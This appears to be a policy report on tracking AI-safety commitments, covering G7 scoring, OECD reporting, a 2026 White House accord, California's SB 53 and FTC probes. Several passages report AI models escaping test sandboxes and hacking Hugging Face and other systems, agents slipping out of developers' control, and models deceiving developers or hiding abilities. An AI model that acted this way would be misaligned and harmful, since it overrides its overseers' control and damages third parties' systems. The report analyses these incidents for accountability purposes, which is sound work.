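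### One G7 promise, scored three ways

At their June 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, G7 leaders promised to step up efforts to make their approaches to AI governance more interoperable, meaning that a company following one member's rules could more easily satisfy another's. The scoring period ran until the next summit, in Canada in June 2025. The grades below are illustrative, not the group's published scores.

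For the United States, the evidence points both ways. In November 2024 the Biden administration hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. In February his administration refused to sign the Paris statement. The grade depends on the guideline:

| What the guideline requires | US score | G7 average if the other seven members get +1 |
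|---|---|---|
| At least one new step towards cooperation | +1 | 100% |
| Steps sustained through the whole period | 0 | 93.75% |
| No step backwards that outweighs progress | −1 | 87.5% |

All three readings are defensible because the leaders did not specify how much more interoperable their rules should become. The group sensibly publishes its guidelines, so critics can see which reading produced the score. But a single score for "the United States" for the year also merges two administrations with opposite policies. A dated entry for each event would show the change.

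A promise can also be so easy to keep that every state gets full marks. In May 2023, G7 leaders asked their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks about generative AI, by the end of that year. The talks took place, and in October the leaders published a code of conduct for AI developers. Each member would deserve +1 for taking part in the talks, giving a score of 100%.

The choice of commitments matters as much as the grading. Analysts score only a selection of promises, which must also cover war, trade, climate and health, so a year's score on AI may rest on one or two promises out of many. The G7 will look diligent if they pick a promise to hold talks, but may look negligent if they pick one to align regulation. A fairer summary would give the number of AI promises made at the summit and the number scored, and would separate promises to meet or discuss from promises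 to change something.

### Companies' own answers at the OECD

The Hiroshima code of conduct has a separate system of checks for companies. The code lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, from testing for risks before release to labelling AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a standard questionnaire in seven parts, covering risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, labelling of content, safety research and benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers online.

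At the launch, 13 companies pledged to take part, seven of them Japanese and six American. They included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. By September 2025 the OECD's analysts had 20 reports from organisations of very different sizes. They found that large technology companies described more advanced practices, particularly for risks to society as a whole. Watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content were still uncommon outside some of the large firms.

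Those findings are based on what companies wrote, which the OECD does not audit, so they have the same weakness as the reports under the election accord. Participation is also voluntary, so the reports over-represent companies comfortable describing their practices, and 20 reports cannot show how the industry as a whole behaves.

The standard questions are still an advantage over the election accord's reports, because an empty or evasive answer is easy to spot next to a competitor's full one. Researchers can also test the answers. If a company writes that outside experts examine its models before release, a researcher can look for evidence in the system card for its latest model and record any mismatch. The OECD could make this easier by asking companies to support each main claim with a document or the name of an evaluator.

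Neither method will cover the Paris Declaration without adaptation. The Toronto group scores G7 commitments, and only two of the six confirmed governments, Canada and France, are G7 members. The OECD framework tracks companies under a different code and has no questions for governments about whistleblower channels. The signatories could fill part of the gap by publishing their OECD answers in the new repository and having each government report yearly on its own promises. They have not announced either step, and the declaration is less than a month old.

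## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, eight days after the leaders' call at the UN, President Trump had lunch at the White House with nearly two dozen technology executives. He and six of them, representing six American companies, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which sets out the companies' promises about frontier AI. The accord covers fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments, but it has had deadlines since December, which the 2023 commitments never had.

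The lunch followed a run of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. In July, OpenAI models had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had also disclosed an incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump had dismissed fears of catastrophe as "a hoax". But midterm elections were five weeks away, and *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI.

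### Four points on one page

The accord fills one page, with a second for signatures. AI Central, a newsletter on AI policy, counted 308 words. Under its four points, each company should:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways"
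2. empower an internal team to make sure the controls work and that staff fix any problems
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work
4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this, receive everyone's reports and make sure that problems are fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

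The word "should" makes the four points look like advice, and AI Central complained that the document uses it throughout. But in the last sentence, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies state that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. A tracker should record both the "should" wording and this commitment, because the former sets a standard for every frontier developer and the latter covers only the six that signed.

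Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it and creates no certification. None of the published quotations from the accord includes the phrase "morally binding". The phrase is still worth recording because a company would find it harder to argue later that it had only endorsed suggestions.

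### Who signed

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended but did not sign, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two Palantir executives. The article does not explain why they did not sign.

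Amazon and Microsoft are notably absent from the accord. Both develop large models, signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, and have published safety frameworks. Microsoft evidently does not object to voluntary promises in general, since it signed the Paris Declaration six weeks later. The absence of AMD and Palantir is easier to explain because neither is mainly a model developer, although Nvidia isn't either, and it signed.

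Reports differ on which company Musk signed for. Duball and The Western Journal list xAI, while Tom's Hardware lists SpaceXAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) calls Musk the founder of xAI, "which is now part of SpaceX". In December the White House listed SpaceX among the companies that had signed. This is the clearest evidence so far that SpaceX accepts a promise made for xAI, though it covers only this accord, not the one from Seoul.

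### What happened to the eight promises of 2023

| 2023 commitment | Counterpart in the 2026 accord |
|---|---|
| 1. Internal and external red-teaming | Partial: monitoring and outside assessment, but no mention of red-teaming, self-replication or bias |
| 2. Sharing information on dangers | Partial: regular meetings on standards, but no promise to share findings |
| 3. Protecting model weights | None |
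| 4. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | None |
| 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | None |
| 6. Publishing reports on new models | None |
| 7. Research on risks to society | None |
| 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | None |

Together, the Western Journal and the Associated Press quoted about 260 of the accord's 308 words, and the quoted passages do not refer to the 2023 commitments. Five of the accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) had also signed the 2023 commitments. The other 11 of the 16 companies that signed those commitments did not sign the accord.

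The loss of the sixth commitment matters most for record-keeping. In 2023 the companies promised public reports on significant new models, but under the accord each company reports to a committee of its own board. None of the accord's four points requires a company to publish anything.

The accord does add some useful provisions that the 2023 text lacked. Its controls apply during training, whereas the 2023 promise on red-teaming applied to major public releases. This matters because the breakouts happened in tests. The accord also includes a direct promise about models that hack. It requires an outside check of whether the safeguards work and makes a committee of directors responsible for the result. The 2023 commitments specified outside testing of models, but no such chain of responsibility.

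The accord's scope is vaguer than that of the 2023 text, which named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the frontier. The quoted parts of the accord refer to "frontier models" without defining them. An order that Trump signed the same day gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The definition won't help much, because the accord's promises don't depend on the term.

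The accord does not cancel the 2023 promises, which the companies meant to keep until equivalent regulation arrived, because a voluntary accord is not regulation. A tracker should therefore keep two entries for each of the five companies. If it treated the accord as a new version of the 2023 text, its record would lose six promises that nobody had withdrawn.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over "the whole enterprise". In October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One vice chair is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency.

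Descriptions of the task force's job differ. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that the White House launched it to put the accord into practice, and that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation, through which the industry would set its own standards. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump gave it the task of coordinating federal efforts to keep America in the lead. Both can be true, but a task force responsible for keeping America in the lead has some reason to be lenient with the companies.

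The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that this gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

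Counted from 15 October, the 120 days end on 12 February 2027, 12 days after the companies' last deadline. Unless Trump extends the period or gives the job to someone else, there will be little time to follow up with a company that has missed that deadline.

Even so, the follow-up has been better than in 2023, when the White House set up no system to monitor what the companies did. This time, officials called the companies back within ten weeks.

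### The deadlines

On 3 December the task force met representatives of all six companies, and they agreed on five steps with dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The third column below is a suggestion for what a tracker could accept as proof, and the last shows what is still unsettled.

| Due | Promise | What would count as evidence | Left undefined |
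|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its head, its start date, and whether it is separate from the staff who run the controls | Whether an existing safety team counts |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, the contract date and the scope of the work | Who qualifies, what the auditor must publish, and when |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | A public document with dates in it | How far off the dates may be |
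| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards themselves, or a dated summary | Who decides what the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | The date of the meeting, the members and a summary of the findings | What makes a committee independent |

The promises also differ in strength. As quoted in a Reuters report published by CNA (2026), the White House statement says the companies "committed to" having standards in place but only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet. If a company's committee first met in March, the entry should record a missed target rather than a broken promise.

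The roadmap is the only one of the five steps that companies have to announce. A company could form its team, hire its auditor, write its standards and convene its directors without telling the public, and still do everything it agreed to. So on 1 January, outsiders will be able to check only one of the three December promises for certain. If a company has disclosed nothing about the other two, that should count as "no public evidence", as it did in the study of the 2023 commitments.

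Another problem is that companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have standards for the auditor to check against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by 31 January, but as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company's first review may well rely on reports from its own staff.

The accord's largest gap is that it does not define auditors' duties to the public. It does not specify what an auditor must test, and Business Standard notes that it sets no common testing method. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, let the work run for two years and give the findings only to its directors without breaking its commitment. Each auditor could fix most of this by publishing a short statement of what it examined, which standard it used and what it concluded. The statement could leave out details that would help attackers.

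### A record on social media

Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, his social media site, and the White House account on X linked to it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued on the day of the signing, is about the order that renamed AI. The accord's text does not appear to have its own page on the White House website, although the site's menu links to a page for another pledge, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

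That is still more open than the government's framework for testing models, which officials discussed with the companies in August and kept private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. But without a standard copy to check against, small errors are spreading:

- According to the Associated Press, the companies think it may make sense to turn the steps into "laws and regulations". In The Western Journal's version, it is "laws or regulations".
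- Duball quotes a promise that models will not hack or access systems "in intended ways", which reverses the meaning.

Neither mistake does much harm by itself. For the 2023 commitments, though, anyone can settle such a question in a minute by opening the archived page.

The record of the deadlines is less secure. The White House published them on the evening of 3 December on Rapid Response 47, one of its X accounts, after Gold had reported them for Semafor. SpaceX acquired X along with xAI, so one of the six companies owns the platform that holds the official record of their deadlines. There is no sign that anyone plans to remove the post, but it has no change log, and whoever runs the account can delete it.

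Most people will know the statement through news reports that shorten it. Reuters replaced part of the sentence about the roadmap with ellipses. The Russian state outlet Sputnik printed the full sentence in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

The exact wording is worth recording because it changed after September. In the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. In the December statement, the company hires an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean a different job. The accord mentions chemical threats, but the December sentence gives only cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. Under the accord, models must avoid accessing systems in "unintended" ways, which the December statement changes to "unexpected" ways. A company whose models have already broken out of a test might well expect it to happen again without intending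 it. These changes may be just a press officer's paraphrases, but the White House has not published anything establishing which text governs. A tracker should save both, with their dates.

### Supporters and critics

Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step" and told reporters that it was a start, not the only thing the companies would ever do. National Law Review considers the external audit the accord's most interesting feature. Banks and public companies already have outsiders test their controls, because managers should not be the only judges of their own work. National Law Review adds that detailed rules for each safeguard could quickly become obsolete. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.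 Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, finds the accord positive in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The accord's main strength may be political, because the Trump administration was now endorsing outside assessment after ending the companies' mandatory safety reports. According to Eastland, Trump's officials had distrusted the groups best placed to evaluate models, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators, so the accord added less to their commitments than to those of the other companies.

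Critics mostly object that the companies will judge their own compliance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster". Amodei, who had just signed it, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

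Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune commentary, asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that auditors must be accredited. The question is still a good one, because each company picks its own auditor and the accord does not define independence. An auditor that depends on one large client has a reason to be lenient.

AI Central also argues that the accord changed nothing because every signatory already had all four layers. It offers no company-by-company evidence for this, and xAI's failing grade in the AI Safety Index is a reason to doubt it. AI Central further claims that the accord asks for less than any signatory had publicly demanded. That is true of Anthropic but hardly of Nvidia, whose chief executive had called the fears a "distraction".

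The stronger argument is that if Congress later turns the four points into law, the signatories will have written rules that suit large companies with existing safety staff, and smaller developers will have to pay to catch up. A self-regulatory organisation run by industry leaders would add to that risk. For now, the accord imposes no costs on companies that haven't signed it.

### Who is tracking it

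No group appears to have opened a public tracker for the accord yet. The closest substitutes are Stan's table of deadlines and Gold's reporting on the task force, but no one has promised to update either. The task force could publish a tracker, since it already meets with the companies, but it has not announced any plan to.

Tracking the accord would be a small job, since five promises by six companies make 30 cells, against the 480 that Wang and colleagues filled for the 2023 commitments. Whoever does it should first record what each company already had in place on 29 September, because an audit contract signed in 2025 would satisfy the December deadline without showing that the accord had any effect. The trackers have until 31 December to publish their tests for each promise.

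## California's SB 53 and the enforcement of published promises

Nobody can sue one of the six companies simply for breaking the September accord. But a public promise can become legally enforceable if a legislature requires companies to keep it, or if officials treat it as a false claim to customers. California has passed a law requiring companies to follow their published safety frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating AI companies, and several states have sued OpenAI for deception.

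### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act made safety frameworks mandatory. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but not all of these developers reported enough.

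Most of the law applies to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations and that had, with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must:

- write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, covering ten subjects that include thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and outside assessment
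- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days together with a justification
- publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model no later than the release
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days
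- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

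Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That limit is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The law also protects employees who manage critical safety risks if they report a violation.

The words "comply with" matter most for people who track commitments, because they make a company's published commitments enforceable. When xAI released a coding model in August 2025 that gave dishonest answers more often than the company's published limit allowed, critics could only complain. If SB 53 had been in force and xAI was large enough to be covered, the attorney general could have argued that the release broke the law.

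Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version in the California Assembly would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their own protocols. According to the California Legislature's analysis, later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

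### When a company weakens its own framework

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each of the ten subjects, but sets no minimum standard for the approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the level of detail frameworks should have as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law.

Suppose a company has promised to release a model only if it answers fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology, and its new model answers 8%. If the company releases the model anyway, it breaks its framework and risks a penalty. But it can legally release the same model if it first replaces the 5% limit with a promise to release only models whose risks it considers acceptable. It must publish the new text with a justification, but no official has to approve it.

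Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, described the minimum the law demands as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". That is a low standard, but it does give legal force to the change log. Companies promised in Seoul to publish their reasons for changing course, but nobody could make them do it. Under the California law, a large developer can face a penalty for failing to disclose that it removed a safeguard.

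However, the 30-day allowance means the public could be reading a policy the company no longer follows. A company could change its framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that the old text would have blocked, and publish the new text on 31 March. The law does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime. The better reading seems to be that the published version does, since the company must comply with a framework that it also publishes, but no court appears to have decided this.

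A company can also keep its legal duties and its wider promises in separate documents. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. Breaking a promise in the scaling policy would therefore not necessarily violate the framework, which California can enforce. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is broader and covers any material statement a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk. A tracker should record which document a company has designated for SB 53 and log promises made elsewhere as voluntary.

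### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The law's first public test came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune).

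The clause at issue in the framework calls for safeguards to stop a model that poses a high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the clause applies only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model.

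The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI had admitted it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

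The evidence on autonomy is suggestive but not conclusive. A model can lead a benchmark without having crossed a particular threshold, but a company that cannot measure an ability well is in a weak position to rule it out. The critics have the stronger case on timing. OpenAI published its reading of the clause in the same report that defended the release, so outsiders could not have challenged it beforehand.

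OpenAI could be liable under SB 53 for failing to follow its own framework even if it honestly misread it, because the law's good-faith exception protects a company's statements about compliance but not its conduct. If the clarification changed the rule, OpenAI also had to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 contains no guidance on interpreting an ambiguous framework. In a contract dispute, a court may interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule here would discourage vague drafting.

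Nolan describes public allegations rather than a formal filing with the state. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. By early December 2026 it had announced no case over GPT-5.3-Codex. A tracker should mark the entry as alleged and disputed, with no official finding, because the lack of an announced case after ten months does not clear the company.

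### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Accounts of the case give two legal grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, and do not mention SB 53.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why the new law was of little help with the attack itself. Companies must report a "critical safety incident", which usually means a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED's reading that the law expressly excludes OpenAI's test is open to argument, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. Even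 if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

The suit is partly about OpenAI's promises. Bonta called the company's assurances about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, a careful outsider using published documents would have counted about a third of the incidents.

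The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. Their combined penalties would reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, if the state proved 200 violations by each. The court orders Bonta wants could matter more, since they would require OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

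OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has published detailed reports on the incident, and other developers have disclosed similar incidents. That may be a good argument that the suit is unfair, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards. The court has not yet ruled.

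Bonta had already obtained safety promises from OpenAI by another legal route, through negotiations over the company's restructuring. In October 2025 his office reported that OpenAI's concessions included a promise that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). These concessions are firmer than a pledge at a summit because OpenAI made them to an official with power over its charitable assets.

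### How a broken promise becomes deception

Federal law prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the FTC enforces the ban. Under the policy the agency adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if:

1. it is likely to mislead customers
2. those customers are acting reasonably in the circumstances
3. it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices about a product

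The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

"We take safety seriously" would almost certainly fail this test, because no reasonable customer would treat it as a factual claim. "An independent auditor has tested our controls" could pass, because it is either true or false and a business customer might rely on it. Promises about the future fall in between. A promise can be deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, or repeats it after abandoning it, but missing a target is not deceptive in itself.

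The FTC has used this power over a voluntary code before. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges over tracking users of Apple's Safari browser. One of the charges was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code that no law required it to follow. The penalty was possible because Google was already under an FTC order. In a first case, the agency usually obtains an order, and fines follow if the company breaks it.

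In its 2023 inquiry into OpenAI, the commission asked for the company's public statements about its products' abilities, limits and risks, and for any research on how consumers understood the products, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Trackers already keep dated copies of many such statements, but they cannot supply the internal research or show what a company knew when it made a claim.

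States have similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman for deceptive practices in June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office called it the first such case by a state. Eight attorneys general filed another suit in October. The state cases before California's mainly concerned what ChatGPT told its users, including children.

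### Could the FTC enforce the September accord?

The case for it starts with the accord's last sentence, where the companies say they "are committed to doing this". They signed in public, and customers who worry about rogue models might reasonably choose a supplier because it signed. President Trump and people close to him have also pointed to existing law, enforced by agencies such as the FTC, as the alternative to new AI rules, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

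The wording makes such a case difficult. The four points set out only what companies "should" do, so a company could argue that it had endorsed a standard without claiming to meet it. The accord was also not an advertisement. The December deadlines are more precise, but the known text is the White House's statement, so the FTC would have to show that the companies had adopted it as their own claim.

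A later statement by a company would be much easier to act on. Suppose a developer misses its 31 December deadline to hire an outside auditor, but in January its sales page still claims that one checks its controls. That is a false claim to customers about the present. If the developer instead admits that it missed the deadline, it has broken its promise without deceiving anyone. Saying nothing might be the safest course legally, so trackers should ask each company directly and publish the answers, including refusals.

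Enforcement would also depend on the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, who, according to AI Central, has described the labs' safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors. That view could make him more eager to test the labs' claims, but it gives him little reason to hold them to stricter safety standards.

### What is known about the FTC investigation

On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the accord, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but gave no details (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). On 15 October, Axios reported that the agency had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*), and a spokesperson then confirmed this to CBS News.

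Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. One told the New York Times that the FTC would examine unfair and deceptive practices, and had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing Axios' source, reports that the subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency plans to question senior executives. AI Central reports that the agency also wants testimony from METR, which reviewed several of the incidents.

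As of Keith's report, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. There is also no sign that the investigation concerns the accord. If the early steps date from before July, the inquiry began over earlier conduct. A tracker would be wrong to log it as enforcement of the accord.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is the law most similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it will require large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical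 harm. Ziosi and colleagues report that Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, was by contrast drafted by independent experts for the European Commission, and companies choose whether to sign it. Most leading American developers signed, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. A signatory can write its own framework but cannot change the code, which commits it not to proceed with a model if it finds the systemic risks unacceptable. Each company still helps set its own criteria for what is acceptable.

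| Law | Who writes the text | What can lead to a penalty | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company | Breaking its own framework, misleading statements, missing reports | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The company | Much the same | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, with the code | Outside experts write the code, the company its framework | Breaching the Act | European Commission, since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
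| FTC Act | The company, in any claim to customers | Misleading claims or unfair conduct | FTC | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |

The American state laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Attorney General Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

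### Do companies promise less when promises are enforceable?

The main objection to enforcing published promises is that liability falls hardest on the most specific ones. A company can be caught exceeding a number it published, but it usually can't be caught breaking a promise to use good judgement. Lawyers will therefore advise companies to remove the numbers, and trackers will have less to check.

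xAI is the best example in favour of the objection, because it dropped its numerical limits in June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's defence over GPT-5.3-Codex also shows that ambiguous wording can be useful to a company accused of a violation. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than eight weeks after the law took effect, and had moved its legal duties into a separate document.

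The timing does not fit the objection well, however. Google and OpenAI made parts of their frameworks conditional on competitors' behaviour in February and April 2025, months before Newsom signed the law. Anthropic gave other reasons for its change. xAI kept its numbers when it revised its framework to comply with SB 53, and did not cite liability when it later dropped them. These cases show that companies weaken promises with or without a law, but they are too few to show whether the law speeds this up.

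A better test, which nobody appears to have published, would count the checkable promises in each framework before and after 1 January 2026, and compare companies that SB 53 covers with those it doesn't.

Vague wording does not fully protect a company. SB 53 requires every covered company to address all ten subjects in its framework, so a company cannot withdraw the framework. California's public nuisance law and the ban on unfair practices also apply to what a company does, regardless of what it promised.

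Legislators can also reward companies for accepting more scrutiny. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The laws do not require audits, but an audit can help reduce a developer's liability for harm. Auditors will have to register with the state from 2029, though a later order brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. They may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity. The registration rules apply to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor that checks only the September accord would therefore not be covered, but one that also checked a company's SB 53 framework would have to meet the state's test of independence.

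## Evidence that public tracking changes behaviour

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. Most voluntary commitments have no such enforcer, so the case for tracking them depends on whether a public record alone makes companies and governments act differently than they would have without it.

One round of scores cannot show whether public tracking changes behaviour. The scores from Wang and colleagues, for example, do not show what companies would have published without the White House commitments. The effect of a tracker is even harder to isolate, because a company may keep a promise whether or not anyone checks.

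Researchers can get better evidence by scoring the same companies on the same questions several times. If scores rise after the first publication, publication may be the cause, but the whole industry may also have been improving. Comparing rated companies with similar unrated ones deals with that problem, provided the rating agency didn't simply pick the largest or the worst. Even then, a rating can put pressure on unrated competitors, so Sharkey and Bromley (2015), who studied environmental ratings and pollution, also counted how many of each firm's peers had a rating.

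Timing can also be evidence that tracking changed a company's behaviour. If a company publishes a document days after a tracker reports it missing, the tracker is a likely cause, although the company may have been about to publish it anyway.

### Three rounds of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

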